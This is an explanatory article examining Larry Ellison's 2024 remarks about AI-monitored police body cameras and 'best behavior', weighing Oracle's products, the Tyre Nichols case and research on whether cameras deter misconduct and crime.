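# Larry Ellison's September 2024 remarks on AI surveillance and "best behavior"

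## What Ellison said on 12 September 2024, and to whom

Larry Ellison co-founded Oracle, an American company that sells database software, business applications and cloud computing. In September 2024 he was its chairman and chief technology officer. On 12 September, at a meeting for investment analysts, he described a system in which AI monitors video from police cameras as it arrives and reports trouble to a superior. He said the police and everyone else would behave better under this system. He also wanted drones to follow fleeing drivers so that police cars would not have to chase them.

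### The occasion

At Oracle's annual financial analyst meeting, executives present the business to investment analysts and take their questions. The 2024 meeting took place at CloudWorld, the company's conference, and Oracle (2024) announced two days ahead that investors could watch it live online. Ellison gave his conference keynote on the day of that announcement. Tsidulko (2024) reports in *Oracle CloudWorld keynote* that Ellison argued the largest cloud companies should open their systems to one another, and that he welcomed on stage Matt Garman, the head of Amazon's cloud business and a fierce competitor.

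The analysts' meeting had the narrower purpose of helping its audience judge what Oracle's shares are worth. The agenda in *2024 Financial Analyst Meeting* (Bond, 2024) lists, in order, cloud infrastructure, databases, applications, a customer panel, a financial update, questions to Catz and questions to Ellison. Oracle's replay page (Oracle, 2024) gives the length of "Q&A with Larry Ellison" as 1:14:32, compared with 18:50 for Catz's session. Ellison's session makes up nearly a third of the day's video.

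The published accounts don't make clear which question led Ellison to talk about the police. The fullest transcript in print, in 404 Media's *Larry Ellison's AI-Powered Surveillance Dystopia Is Already Here*, opens with the words "Securing schools", which sounds like one item in a list already under way. *Tech titan Larry Ellison teases AI-powered surveillance state*, from the conservative outlet Blaze Media, reports that he had been talking about surveillance in health and education before he raised law enforcement. He was probably going through industries one after another and had reached policing.

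Elsewhere in the session, Ellison described a sushi dinner at which he and Elon Musk "begged" Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, to sell them more AI chips (Fortune, 2024). Philip Lukens, a former police chief in Alliance, Nebraska, covered the session in *AI in policing* for the trade site Police1. He picked out the cost and security of Oracle's cloud, AI's need for large amounts of data, networks of connected devices, and systems that make fewer errors because they use less human labour. A police force whose cameras send video continuously is a convenient example of all of these.

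### The passage in order

Ellison discussed schools first, saying, "We think we can absolutely lock down schools." He said AI cameras would immediately recognise a person who did not belong on campus, and someone would get an alert. He did not explain how the software would tell such a person from a parent or a new pupil.

He then turned to police body cameras, which he said Oracle had "completely redesigned". Its version consists of two lenses on a vest, attached to a smartphone the officer wears. He put its price at $70, and the price of a normal body camera at "I don't know, $7,000". The hundredfold difference therefore depends on a guess. It also compares a pair of lenses with a complete device, since the $70 apparently leaves out the phone.

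Officers can switch ordinary body cameras off, and 404 Media, though otherwise scathing about the speech, agrees with Ellison that this is a well-documented problem. Ellison said Oracle's camera is always on. An officer who wants privacy asks for it aloud, whether for two minutes in the bathroom or an hour at lunch with friends. Ellison first said that Oracle would then turn the camera off, but immediately corrected himself: "we don't really turn it off." The camera keeps recording, but nobody can view that part of the footage without a court order.

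Ellison did not make clear whether the AI also stops monitoring during breaks. He promised, "We won't listen in, unless there's a court order," then began his next sentence with "But" and said the video goes back to headquarters, where "AI is constantly monitoring" it. He may have meant that the monitoring resumes when the break ends, or that it never pauses.

He then discussed "this terrible case in Memphis", the January 2023 killing of Tyre Nichols, in which five police officers "basically beat to death another citizen". With Oracle's cameras, he argued, "that can't happen because it'd be on TV at headquarters", where everyone would see it.

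The best-known lines come next. Ellison said the police would be "on their best behavior" because "we're constantly watching and recording" all that happens. "Citizens will be on their best behavior," he then said, giving almost the same reason but with "recording and reporting" in place of "watching and recording". He called the result "unimpeachable" and went straight back to police cars, which have cameras too. He gave no example of a citizen behaving better and named no offence that the cameras would prevent. In the transcript, the claim about citizens is a single sentence in a passage about supervising police officers.

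Ellison said that AI, rather than a person, would monitor the feeds. Such software analyses video as it arrives and alerts a person when it detects a specified kind of event. In a case like Memphis, it would recognise the altercation and set off an alarm, and the chief of police would hear of it immediately. "Every police officer is going to be supervised at all times," he said, with problems reported to "the sheriff or the chief or whoever we need to take control".

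In this part of the speech, Ellison did not distinguish between two ways monitored cameras could curb police abuse. One is deterrence, where officers hold back because they expect to be caught and punished. The other is interruption, where a superior learns of a beating while it is happening and stops it. Interruption can work even on an officer who has forgotten the camera or does not care about it, but only if the software recognises the beating and somebody reacts in time.

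Ellison ended with drones. He said a drone reaches the scene "way faster than a police car" and that police should give up high-speed chases and let a drone follow the driver, which he called "very simple". In his final example, an autonomous drone spots a forest fire, drops down and looks for a person near the heat, who may have left a campfire unattended or may be an arsonist.

### Products and predictions

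Ellison switched between describing products Oracle already had and describing a future, often within a sentence or two, and his verb tenses are the best guide to which he meant. He described the body camera's lenses, its price, its continued recording after a request for privacy, and its transmission to headquarters all in the present tense. Oracle did have a line of police products by then, the Oracle Public Safety Suite, announced in November 2022. He also used the present tense when he said, "We're using AI to monitor the video". He said the cars "have cameras on them" and added, "I think we have a squad car someplace", probably referring to a vehicle on display at the conference.

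Ellison described the results of this equipment in the conditional or future tense. The chief "would be" notified, an alarm "is going to go off", and every officer "is going to be" supervised. He presented AI monitoring as something Oracle was already doing, but the scene that made it attractive, in which software recognises a beating and a chief stops it, was hypothetical. He cited no police force where it had happened. He claimed even less about schools, saying "We think we can."

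"We have drones" is the hardest phrase to interpret, because Ellison did not say whether Oracle made drones, sold another company's, or connected its software to those that police forces already fly. His use of "we" is also ambiguous elsewhere. It seems to mean Oracle when "we" promise not to listen in, but sounds more like the police when "we" need somebody to take control of a situation. It could mean either when "we" are recording and reporting what citizens do.

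At the start of the day, Bond, of Oracle's investor relations department, showed slides with a warning that statements about future plans carry "material risks and uncertainties" and that an outline of product direction is "not a commitment to deliver any material, code, or functionality". Companies include similar wording in nearly every investor presentation, so it does not show that Oracle was especially cautious about the police products. It does show that Oracle expected its audience not to treat that day's talk about future products as a commitment.

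### What Oracle stood to gain

When Ellison spoke to the analysts, Oracle's growth depended more and more on AI. Three days earlier, Oracle (2024) had reported quarterly revenue of $13.3 billion, up 7 per cent year on year. Revenue from cloud infrastructure, the rented computing that customers use to train and run AI, had risen 45 per cent to $2.2 billion. In the previous quarter, Oracle had signed more than 30 AI contracts worth over $12.5 billion in total, including one with OpenAI to train ChatGPT.

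On the day of the meeting, Oracle raised its revenue target for the 2026 financial year to more than $66 billion. Analysts had expected $65 billion, according to Visible Alpha, a firm that compiles their forecasts. Oracle projected more than $104 billion for 2029, compared with the analysts' consensus of $97 billion. Capital spending was to double within the year to $15 billion, according to Quartr's *Oracle (ORCL) Financial Analyst Meeting 2024 summary* (2026). People who hear plans on that scale want to know what the computing is for, and Ellison's examples (schools, police, drones, forest fires) gave them uses that run continuously.

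Oracle would earn money from policing in two ways, because it sells both the cameras and software and the storage and computing they would run on. A $70 camera makes good business sense because an always-on camera produces far more video to store and analyse than one that an officer starts at each encounter. 404 Media described the feeds as streaming to Oracle's data centres, with Oracle holding footage that a public police department would otherwise keep. In his printed remarks, Ellison mentions only "headquarters", but his promise that "we won't listen in" implies that Oracle could.

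This explains why he made his claims so confidently, though it doesn't make them false. He was describing a market to people whose job is to value companies, and no one there was responsible for raising the questions a police union or a civil liberties lawyer would ask. The police business was a small part of what investors took away. Visible Alpha does not mention it among the day's key observations, and Quartr's summary, which draws on a transcript of the event, omits it.

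### How good the record is

404 Media worked from a video clip of 4 minutes 39 seconds, about 6 per cent of the session, and credits Business Insider with the first report. Its article wrongly calls Ellison the chief executive, but its transcript is consistent with other accounts. Blaze Media independently transcribed several lines, and Lukens, writing for Police1, summarised the whole argument. All three accounts include the camera that keeps recording, the court order and the AI that watches.

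The differences are in the wording, and most are trivial. 404 Media quotes Ellison as saying the police "would be" on their best behavior, while the Latin Times, citing Business Insider, has "will be". "Would be" makes good conduct depend on the system being in place, while "will be" predicts it outright, though the distinction matters little in a sales talk. Every version uses "will be" for citizens. Blaze Media also keeps a stumble, "recording — watching and recording", that 404 Media cleaned up.

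The two transcriptions differ most on the court order. In one, "a judge will order" the release of the "so-called bathroom break". In the other, Ellison says "we will judge" and then seems to act out somebody asking to see the footage. He was evidently speaking in fragments, and both versions mean that a court can open the private part of the recording. But the exact wording is too uncertain to support an argument about Oracle's legal safeguards.

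Later articles need more careful reading. *Larry Ellison once predicted ‘citizens will be on their best behavior’* (Ma, 2025) puts the line about citizens after the line about supervising officers, reversing their order in the transcript. It also reports that Ellison mentioned cameras on front doors. The transcript of the clip doesn't include them, so either he mentioned them elsewhere in the session or a reporter added them. This matters because a network that includes private doorbell cameras would record far more of ordinary life than one limited to police equipment.

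Oracle has done little to settle such points. Fortune asked the company for clarification within days of the meeting, but officials did not respond (Hetzner, 2024, *Larry Ellison predicts rise of the modern surveillance state*). Fortune tried again a year later, when Oracle was about to take a central part in running TikTok's American business, and Ma reported that the company "didn't immediately respond". Neither article cites any explanation from Ellison, nor does TechRadar's later *Quote of the day by Oracle co-founder Larry Ellison*, which presents the remark as a "dire warning" from a man worried about surveillance. The transcript contradicts that reading, because Ellison was recommending the system and his company had the cameras to sell.

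## Police cameras watched continuously by AI

In Ellison's system for the police, a body camera records continuously, the video streams to headquarters, software detects an event, an alarm reaches a supervisor, and the supervisor intervenes. The system can interrupt a beating only if all five steps work within a few minutes. Deterrence depends more on whether officers expect the alarm and a punishment after it.

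### What each step needs

Continuous recording takes away an officer's choice of when to film, but the camera can still miss what happens. A chest-mounted camera may capture very little of a close struggle, and the officer can turn away, cover the camera or take it off.

Streaming needs a mobile connection that can carry live video from every officer on shift. When coverage drops, a camera can store footage and send it later. This preserves the evidence, but the footage arrives too late to trigger an alarm during the incident.

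Detection is probably the hardest step, because police officers may lawfully use force. When software recognises a struggle, either it or a supervisor must determine whether the video shows an arrest or an assault. If 176 officers each worked 40 hours a week, even one false alarm per 100 hours of video would give supervisors about 70 false alarms a week, or ten a day. A less sensitive setting would reduce that number, but the software would miss more real assaults.

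The alarm has to reach someone who is awake, has time to look at the video and is willing to act against a colleague. Ellison suggested the sheriff or the chief, but neither can be on duty every night. A supervisor at headquarters can radio an order or send other officers. The order works only if the officers on the scene obey it, and the other officers need time to drive there.

### What Oracle sells

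Oracle's own documents cover the first two steps fairly well and the rest hardly at all. When Oracle (2022) announced the Public Safety Suite, it offered body cameras that "can activate automatically upon dispatch". A camera that starts on dispatch is different from one that never stops. Oracle also offered live video to a colleague in a remote location, such as a command centre, who would give officers guidance and support. Steve Seoane, who ran the business, said this would make the scene "less isolating and emotionally charged" for officers.

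The offer had changed little by October 2025, a year after the speech. In its service descriptions, Oracle (2025) lists a wearable camera, a SIM card and a connection to the suite. The camera records encounters with the public and gives a remote colleague a live view. The entry does not include AI detection of events, and none of the nine core services in the catalogue is AI monitoring. Oracle does list at least one product there that is labelled as still in development, so it could have listed AI monitoring in the same way.

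Police1's *Up close inside Oracle's connected bodycam built for today's officers*, a promotional piece about the model Oracle showed at a police chiefs' conference in Denver that month, describes the closest match to Ellison's always-on camera. The camera still has a record button, but it also captures footage continuously in the background and stores it on the device, which holds 256 gigabytes. Jason Wine, a product director at Oracle, said a department could recover up to five days of video "even if an officer forgets to hit record". The camera has its own storage and mobile connection, so it seems different from the $70 pair of lenses plugged into a phone that Ellison described.

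Background recording of this kind helps investigators after the event, but it cannot alert headquarters while the footage is still only on the officer's camera. Supervisors can watch a live stream, according to Police1, but someone has to decide to watch it.

Oracle does use AI elsewhere in the suite. Oracle (2025) announced features at the Denver conference including an assistant that draws charts, voice commands for checking number plates, and searches in plain English. Officers can also choose to hear an alert when a records check on someone they have stopped turns up a safety warning. Ellison's alarm would instead notify a chief about the officer. Oracle's *Public Safety* page also lists live transcription of body-camera audio, which could in principle feed software that listens for threats or screams. Oracle presents transcription as a way to improve officers' safety and fill in reports,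 and doesn't advertise it for detecting threats or screams.

The customers Oracle has named are small. Oracle (2023) mentioned several departments in California, Colorado, Minnesota and Texas without naming them. Oracle (2024) announced that the police of the Round Rock school district in Texas, which has 55 campuses and more than 47,000 students, were using the suite by March 2024. Emergency agencies in Archuleta County, Colorado, started using it the same month, according to Oracle (2025). Oracle also sells connections to other companies' camera systems, so departments that buy the suite may not use Oracle's body camera.

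The sheriff's office in Wright County, Minnesota, which previously had no body cameras, is adopting Oracle's. Oracle (2025) reported on 20 October that 70 per cent of the office's 176 sworn personnel were already using the new camera and that the rest would have it within two weeks. Live streaming to the command centre was planned for the next phase, so the customer Oracle chose to showcase did not yet have live video for AI to monitor thirteen months after Ellison told investors that "AI is constantly monitoring video".

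### The killing of Tyre Nichols

Ellison said the Memphis beating "can't happen" under his system because headquarters would see it. The unusually detailed record of that night is evidence against this claim.

On 7 January 2023, Memphis officers pulled Tyre Nichols, aged 29, from his car at a traffic stop. He ran, and officers caught him minutes later near his parents' home and beat him. He died in hospital on 10 January. According to the city's account in *Tyre Nichols death* (Deliso, Shapiro and colleagues, 2023), one of the three officers who made the stop did not activate his body camera, and only two body cameras were on after the chase. Their footage was blurry at times, and only a police surveillance camera on a light pole clearly showed officers punching and kicking Nichols in the head and hitting him with a baton (Michigan Public, 2023).

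Federal prosecutors allege that some of the gaps were deliberate. They say two of the officers, Demetrius Haley and Justin Smith, switched their cameras on only after the assault, according to The Black Wall Street Times' *5 Memphis ex cops indicted by grand jury in Tyre Nichols death* (2023). This would explain why some officers' cameras recorded the aftermath but not the beating. Another officer, Emmitt Martin, moved his camera where it would not film the blows, according to the indictment quoted in The Daily Memphian's *Five former officers in Tyre Nichols case federally indicted*. Martin took a plea deal and later testified that he threw the camera down to keep the assault off the recording, according to ABC News' *Ex-officer testifies he beat a 'helpless' Tyre Nichols then lied about it*.

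Ellison's always-on camera would have solved part of this problem by filming the traffic stop from the missing angle and preventing Haley and Smith from starting their recordings late. But it would have shown little once it was on the ground. A well-designed system might raise an alarm whenever a camera comes off during an arrest, though Ellison didn't mention this.

The light-pole camera matters more to his argument, because someone may have been watching through it. It belonged to SkyCop, a network of more than 2,000 cameras that Memphis police can view and steer from a control room with 30 large screens. In the video, the camera pans too far right, corrects to the left and zooms in on the officers. In VICE News' *A Controversial 'SkyCop' Caught Memphis Police Beating Tyre Nichols*, Joe Patty, the former police lieutenant who installed the camera, says it "did not move on its own" and that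 a person must have been operating it. Patty consults for SkyCop and handles its press inquiries, so he is not a neutral witness, but he knew the equipment, and the camera's movements fit his account. VICE News does not report what the operator understood or whether the operator told anyone.

If Patty is right, the beating was already "on TV at headquarters" and nobody stopped it. The operator may have thought the officers were struggling with a dangerous suspect, or may have had no clear duty to report colleagues. AI could help by automatically alerting a senior officer, which wouldn't depend on a junior employee's willingness to speak up. But it would still have had very little time. The Associated Press' *What to know about the video showing Tyre Nichols' fatal beating* says the barrage of blows lasted almost three minutes. In that time, the software would have had to recognise the assault,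 a supervisor to look at the video and believe it, and the officers to obey the order to stop.

The officers might also have had the wrong supervisor. After the beating, a lieutenant went to the home of Nichols's parents and told them he was "intoxicated". The autopsy found only low levels of alcohol and THC, the active ingredient of marijuana.

Cameras did not deter police in Memphis either. Officers beat Nichols in front of a SkyCop camera, which has flashing blue lights so that people will notice it. Body cameras afterwards recorded officers laughing, bragging about the assault and exchanging a high five. Presumably they either forgot the cameras or expected nobody to check the footage.

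The footage undermined the officers' account, so the Memphis case is good evidence that cameras can expose a crime, though not that they make one impossible. The officers' first report stated that Nichols had "started to fight" and had grabbed an officer's gun. The released videos did not support either claim, according to CNN's *5 former police officers involved in deadly beating of Tyre Nichols indicted*. Three officers wrote that they had used "soft hands", meaning holds and pressure with little risk of injury. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Five Former Memphis Police Officers Charged with Federal Civil Rights* includes a charge that all five conspired to mislead their supervisor. A supervisor watching the video would have been much harder to mislead.

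### Whether cameras change how officers behave

Hetzner, writing in Fortune, cited two other cases against Ellison's claim. Derek Chauvin, the Minneapolis officer who murdered George Floyd, was filmed for more than nine minutes in broad daylight, although Hetzner allows that Chauvin may not have known about the camera. Danny Torres, a Miami-Dade officer, did have reason to know he was on camera. His colleagues' body cameras filmed him using excessive force on the American football player Tyreek Hill during a traffic stop, and the department suspended him. Cases like these show that cameras don't always deter misconduct, but they can't show how many officers held back because of a camera, since there is no video of assaults that didn't happen.

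In a randomised trial published in 2019, David Yokum, Anita Ravishankar and Alexander Coppock had body cameras assigned by lot among 2,224 officers in Washington, D.C. The effects on use of force and on complaints from the public were very small and statistically insignificant. In a 2020 systematic review of 30 studies, Cynthia Lum and colleagues found that complaints tended to fall when officers wore cameras, but use of force did not fall consistently. They also found some evidence that cameras reduce force where officers have less freedom to switch them off, which supports Ellison's design, though they thought it needed more testing.

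Lukens, the former police chief who reviewed the speech for Police1, also noted that some studies find no significant effect on police use of force, and he cautioned against assuming that constant monitoring will do better. 404 Media attributed the weak results to the fact that officers caught on film often escape severe consequences.

None of this tests AI monitoring directly. In an ordinary trial, an officer wears a camera whose footage probably won't be watched unless somebody complains. Under Ellison's system, software would examine all of it within seconds. If deterrence depends on the chance of getting caught, he is proposing a far bigger change than the researchers measured. A null result for ordinary cameras could mean either that officers don't care about being watched or that they have realized nobody is watching.

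A proper test would give every officer a camera but have software review the footage from only half of them, chosen at random. Researchers would need to count false alarms as well as uses of force, and check whether monitored officers simply made fewer stops. The effect would also depend on what departments did after an alarm. If they rarely punish officers whose misconduct is already on video, faster detection will not deter officers for long.

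### The footage nobody watches

The best argument for Ellison's idea is that human supervisors cannot watch everything. The sheriff's cameras in Spokane County, Washington, produce thousands of hours of video a month, most of it unwatched, according to *How Sheriffs Can Get Body Camera AI Right* (2026), a commentary from the R Street Institute, a think tank. The city police in Spokane spend about 11 minutes of staff time just to blur and cut each minute of video for public release. In Memphis, the city councillor JB Smiley told VICE News after Nichols's death that he wanted all SkyCop footage regularly reviewed for police misconduct as well as crime. A person could hardly do that for 2,000 cameras, but software might be able to.

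Officers also switch cameras off when it suits them. According to ABC News' *Ex-officer testifies in tears he's sorry for Tyre Nichols beating*, Desmond Mills, one of the five officers charged in Memphis, testified that Haley did not always turn his camera on. A department that relies on officers to start recording will tend to lose the footage it most needs.

Other police technology is moving in Ellison's direction, but more slowly than he suggested. The US Department of Justice recently awarded Spokane County almost $1 million for AI that finds arrests, pursuits and uses of force in body-camera video and indexes them, so supervisors can search for every use of force without waiting for a complaint. A person must still judge each incident, and the system doesn't send anyone to intervene. Police in Edmonton, Canada, were also cautious when they tried facial recognition on body cameras in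 2025. Their system compared faces with a list of about 7,000 people but sent officers no live alerts, and investigators reviewed the matches afterwards.

Checking the AI's work may reduce the time it saves. The R Street commentary describes a 2024 randomised trial at the University of South Carolina of software that drafts police reports from body-camera audio. Officers saved time on drafting but spent it checking the drafts. The trial tested report writing rather than the monitoring of conduct, but supervisors who have to verify every alarm would face a similar trade-off.

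### Privacy, stress and custody of the video

Lukens objected that a camera that keeps recording through a bathroom break leaves officers with no reasonable expectation of privacy, and that some unions and departments might not realise this. Ellison's answer was to require a court order. Wine does not mention that safeguard when describing the product, and says a department recovers background footage "through a secure portal". Oracle may have further controls, but a union would want them in the contract. Many officers would accept being filmed during an arrest, but filming them at lunch, on a promise that no one will look, is a lot to ask when almost all of the benefit comes from filming arrests.

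Members of the public have a similar complaint. Many departments let people ask an officer to turn the camera off, as a victim describing an assault at home might want to do. If the officer agrees but the camera keeps recording, he has misled her, perhaps unknowingly. Lukens warned that this would erode trust. Ellison described privacy requests only from officers.

Lukens also cited unnamed research linking administrative oversight to stress and staff shortages, and he wanted AI supervision to serve as mentoring. This seems right but incomplete, because the design of the alarm would also matter a great deal. An officer who gets a call from the chief after every false alarm will learn to avoid situations that trigger the alarm, including some in which he ought to act.

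404 Media's larger concern is that a company would hold and analyse the video. Access to police footage already varies across the United States because each state has its own public records law, and a private host raises further questions about who can see a recording and when. Oracle's promoters present this arrangement as an advantage, with Police1 assuring departments that their data "stays protected under Oracle's control". Footage held by the police can also be hard to obtain. Smiley said the Memphis police often refused to show theirs to the city council. A department that buys continuous monitoring would need to decide in advance who can see the alarms as well as the video, because a record of every alarm that a supervisor ignored would be among the most useful evidence the system produced.

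## The claim that citizens will behave better

The word "citizens" in Ellison's remark could mean only people who meet police officers wearing cameras, such as drivers at traffic stops, suspects and witnesses. It could also mean everyone in public who is in view of a connected camera, whether or not an officer is nearby. The narrower claim was already common in debates about body cameras.

### Which citizens he meant

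The sentence falls between remarks about police officers and squad cars, which favours the narrow reading. The phrase "best behavior" had also been used about police cameras before Ellison's remarks. Blitz (2015), in *Police Body-Worn Cameras*, quotes a police chief as saying, "Everyone is on their best behavior when the cameras are running." The chief explicitly included the public. In Miller and Toliver (2014), *Implementing a Body-Worn Camera Program*, Chuck Wexler, head of the Police Executive Research Forum, similarly wrote that departments often saw better conduct from the people their cameras recorded.

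Ellison's phrase "everything that's going on" supports the broad reading because it covers more than encounters with the police. So does the context, since he had just proposed AI cameras for schools and was about to propose drones. An always-on body camera would also film people who have no dealings with the officer, such as passers-by and diners at the next table.

Ellison was probably thinking of police encounters when he said citizens would behave better. But he did not limit the claim to those encounters, and Oracle has not narrowed it since, so it is fair to test both the claim about police encounters and the general one.

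### How reporters changed the sentence

Business Insider published the first report, by Kenneth Niemeyer, on 15 September 2024. In a copy posted by a forum user called remotelove, the article opens on a suburban street that feels like a "Ring doorbell panopticon". A panopticon is a prison designed so that a guard can see every inmate. Niemeyer writes that AI would watch security cameras, police body cameras, doorbell cameras and dashboard cameras. He then quotes Ellison on supervising every police officer, followed by his claim that citizens will behave better.

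404 Media's transcript puts the line about citizens earlier, before the alarm and the supervision. The Latin Times also puts it directly after the line about the police, as does Novak's *Xprize Founder Insists All the New Tech That's Surveilling Humans Makes Us 'Behave Better'* (2026), which includes a video clip of the remarks. Business Insider therefore probably joined two passages in reverse order, though Ellison may have repeated himself. Interface's *AI-powered surveillance is going to keep us on our best behaviour* (2024) places the line at the end of the call, next to a remark about "opportunities to exploit AI".

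The order of the sentences affects their meaning. In Business Insider's version, AI reports a problem officer to "the appropriate person", and the next sentence attributes citizens' good behavior to "recording and reporting", so it sounds as if the AI will report citizens too. In 404 Media's version, the sentence about citizens is paired with the one about the police.

The doorbell cameras, which are missing from 404 Media's transcript, also widen the claim. Niemeyer mentions them only in his own paraphrase.

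Other outlets repeated these choices. Landymore's *Billionaire Drools That "Citizens Will Be on Their Best Behavior"* (2024) kept Business Insider's order and joined the two quotations with "he added". An Ars Technica passage, which beSpacific reposted as *Omnipresent AI cameras will ensure good behavior*, kept the mention of doorbell cameras and described AI systems that "constantly monitor citizens".

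People repeated the quotation whenever Ellison was in the news. In January 2025 he stood beside President Trump at the White House for the announcement of Stargate, a plan to build AI data centres with OpenAI and SoftBank. The next month, Naked Capitalism's *Larry Ellison’s Dark Vision for OUR Future* (2025) reprinted Business Insider's version. Ma quoted it in September 2025, when Oracle was about to help run TikTok in the United States. After that deal, Waldman wrote in *Congrats on Joining the Ubiquitous Surveillance Panopticon* that Ellison had said it "recently". By June 2026 TechRadar was describing the sales pitch as a "dire warning".

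### Orwell and China

404 Media and TechRadar compared Ellison's system to George Orwell's *1984*. In the novel, people behave because they can never tell whether somebody is watching them through the screen on the wall. Ellison's AI would watch all the time, so that part of the comparison is fair. But Orwell's state punishes disloyal thoughts, while Ellison did not specify what would count as bad behaviour or who would decide. The comparison is therefore more useful for asking who controls the system than for describing what he proposed.

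Hetzner compared the system with China's social credit system, which he described as controlling behaviour through cameras and facial recognition. But social credit consists mostly of government records and blacklists, for example of companies that break regulations and people who ignore court-ordered debts. Chinese police separately run large camera networks, which are much closer to what Ellison described.

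### Do cameras make people behave better?

On the narrow reading, the best test of Ellison's claim is whether people treat officers better when the officers wear cameras. Barak Ariel and colleagues pooled ten body-camera trials in 2016 and found that assaults on officers were more common on shifts with cameras. This result does not support Ellison's claim, though officers may have reported more assaults when they had video as evidence.

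More research supports the broad reading. *CCTV surveillance for crime prevention* (Piza, Welsh, Farrington and colleagues, 2019) combined 76 evaluations of public cameras from four decades. Each compared the change in crime in an area with cameras to the change in a similar area without them. Overall, crime fell by about 13 per cent relative to the areas without cameras, but the effect depended heavily on the type of crime.

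| Type of crime | Evaluations | Change in areas with cameras |
|---|---|---|
| All crime | 76 | 13% lower |
| Drug crime | 6 | 20% lower |
| Vehicle crime | 23 | 14% lower |
| Property crime | 22 | 14% lower |
| Violent crime | 29 | No significant change |
| Disorder | 5 or 6 | No significant change |

These percentages come from the College of Policing's summary. Gaffney, Jolliffe and White (2023), in *CCTV Toolkit technical report*, convert the same results differently and put the overall reduction at 10 per cent. They add that cameras can raise recorded crime by helping the police find offences, which could hide some of the benefit.

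People who steal cars often plan ahead and can choose another street, whereas people who start fights are often drunk or angry and may not think about cameras. This probably explains much of the difference. The difference weakens Ellison's claim, because most people would consider not attacking anyone one of the most important parts of good behaviour.

The effect also varies by place, though reviews differ on where cameras work best. Piza and colleagues found the largest reductions in crime, of over a third, in car parks. A 2017 review by Alexandrie of seven randomised or natural experiments, as summarised by the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing, found no effect in parking facilities but reductions of 24 to 28 per cent in public streets and urban subway stations, mostly in property crime.

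### Why someone has to respond

The strongest evidence for Ellison's claim comes from comparing cameras that somebody watches live with cameras that only record. In the 2019 review, crime fell by about 15 per cent where operators monitored the cameras, but where nobody did, the change was about 2 per cent and not statistically significant. Ellison wants software to watch every feed, which could turn many unwatched cameras into monitored ones.

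But an operator is only useful if the police respond. Gaffney and colleagues describe English control rooms where staff saw crimes happening but had no direct line to the police. They had to ring 999, and their calls got no priority over anybody else's.

Suppose software notices nine in ten thefts and the police act on one in ten of its alerts. A thief then has a 9 per cent chance of facing a response. Perfect software would raise this to only 10 per cent, while acting on twice as many alerts would raise it to 18 per cent. Once detection is good, having more officers available matters much more than having better AI.

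Eric Piza and three colleagues tested closer camera monitoring with a quick police response in Newark, New Jersey, in a randomised trial published in 2015. An extra operator watched selected cameras and could send two patrol cars reserved for the incidents the operator found. Violent crime and disorder fell compared with the control areas, though drug crime hardly changed. Cameras alone usually had not produced such reductions, but the city had to pay for the patrol cars as well as the operator.

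There is much less evidence on AI surveillance. According to Crime Prevention Victoria's summary of the 2019 review, nobody had yet tested how well newer monitoring technologies work. In 2024, Thaddeus Johnson and colleagues compared 268 American cities and linked police use of facial recognition to lower rates of homicide and other serious violence. However, police mostly use facial recognition to identify suspects after a crime, and cities that buy it may differ from others in ways the researchers could not measure.

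France tried something closer to Ellison's idea around the 2024 Paris Olympics, with software designed to detect eight kinds of event, including crowd surges and abandoned objects. An official committee reported mixed results. On the national railway's cameras, the software raised 270 alerts about abandoned objects, of which 62 per cent were false and only 21 alerts were useful. The committee assessed how well the software detected events, not whether people behaved better.

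### School cameras and the word "unimpeachable"

Ellison's proposal to "absolutely lock down schools" is the clearest case of AI cameras watching people who have nothing to do with the police. Lukens, writing for Police1, objected that constitutional limits on searches and schools' own rules about recording children would complicate the plan. Even when schools already have cameras, police cannot always get the footage.

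Errors are a more immediate problem. 404 Media reports that AI weapon scanners in schools have mistaken notebooks for weapons and missed real ones. AI camera systems have made similar mistakes. In October 2025, software analyzing camera footage at Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland, flagged a 16-year-old pupil's bag of Doritos as a possible gun. Police officers arrived with guns drawn, made him kneel and handcuffed him.

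Human checks are the usual safeguard against false alarms, and the school district's security staff had already looked at the image and cancelled the alert. The principal did not realise this and contacted the school's police officer, who called for help. Omnilert, the company that made the software, said the process had functioned as intended.

Ellison called his system "unimpeachable" just after his line about citizens, probably meaning that nobody can argue with video. Blitz makes the more careful claim that video is often much better evidence than an eyewitness's memory. At Kenwood the camera recorded the boy accurately, but the software misread the picture. Even an unimpeachable recording can lead to a false alarm that sends armed officers to a child.

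### Lawful conduct

The main objection to Ellison's claim is that people who think they are being watched may also stop doing things they have every right to do. Lukens described "a fine line" between promoting best behaviour and creating this chilling effect. Ellison's phrase makes the line hard to find, because being on one's best behaviour means more than obeying the law. A citizen on his best behaviour might well avoid a protest, a union meeting or an argument with an officer.

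Cameras may discourage protest more easily than burglary. A burglar keeps what he steals, so he has a good reason to accept some risk. One more person at a march makes little difference to its success, so even a small chance of ending up on a police list may keep someone at home.

The best-known evidence of chilling effects comes from the internet. Jonathon Penney's *Chilling Effects* (2016) compared views of Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects before and after June 2013, when Edward Snowden's leaks revealed mass surveillance by the US National Security Agency. Views fell by about 20 per cent, although reading the articles was legal. However, page views can't show why people stayed away, and reading at home is different from walking past a camera.

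*AI-tocracy* (2023), a study of China by Martin Beraja, Andrew Kao, David Yang and Noam Yuchtman, is closer to Ellison's subject. It used the fact that protests are more likely in good weather. Where local authorities had bought more facial recognition AI, good weather led to less unrest than it did elsewhere. This is evidence that AI surveillance can reduce protest as well as crime. However, the study cannot fully separate people who were afraid to protest from those the police stopped, and the effect may be weaker in countries where the law protects protesters.

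In *We're sleepwalking into an AI surveillance dystopia*, Ball (2026) argues that people have tolerated mass surveillance largely because it worked badly. London is full of cameras, but hardly anyone watches what they record. AI removes that protection. Ball imagines federal agents linking anonymous social media accounts to real names, then using facial recognition to find organisers when they reach a demonstration. He says all the technology for this is already in widespread use. If he is right, better monitoring would strengthen Ellison's case on crime but also increase the threat to protest.

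### Watching in both directions

Ellison did not address this objection, but his speech implies the reply that the police are watched too. Officers and citizens would not be on an equal footing, though Hetzner took Ellison to mean that they would. Ellison's alarms go to a sheriff or a police chief, and he did not offer citizens a way to see them. Body cameras point away from the officer, and Blitz cites the law professor Justin Hansford's warning that such footage exposes everything a citizen does while leaving viewers "blind to the police officers' behavior".

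In June 2026, Peter Diamandis, founder of the Xprize Foundation, which runs competitions for inventors, described a world where nobody can hide from satellites, drones, robots and phones. He writes in Metatrends' *Visibility, Transparency & Trust* that people who know they are being watched "behave better", and that "we now have hard data proving it".

His data are weaker than that. He cites the 13 per cent fall in crime from the 2019 review but not its finding on violence. He also cites an early trial in Rialto, California, where police use of force and complaints against officers fell sharply, and says that work in ten more forces largely confirmed the result. But when Ariel and colleagues pooled ten trials, they found no overall fall in the use of force.

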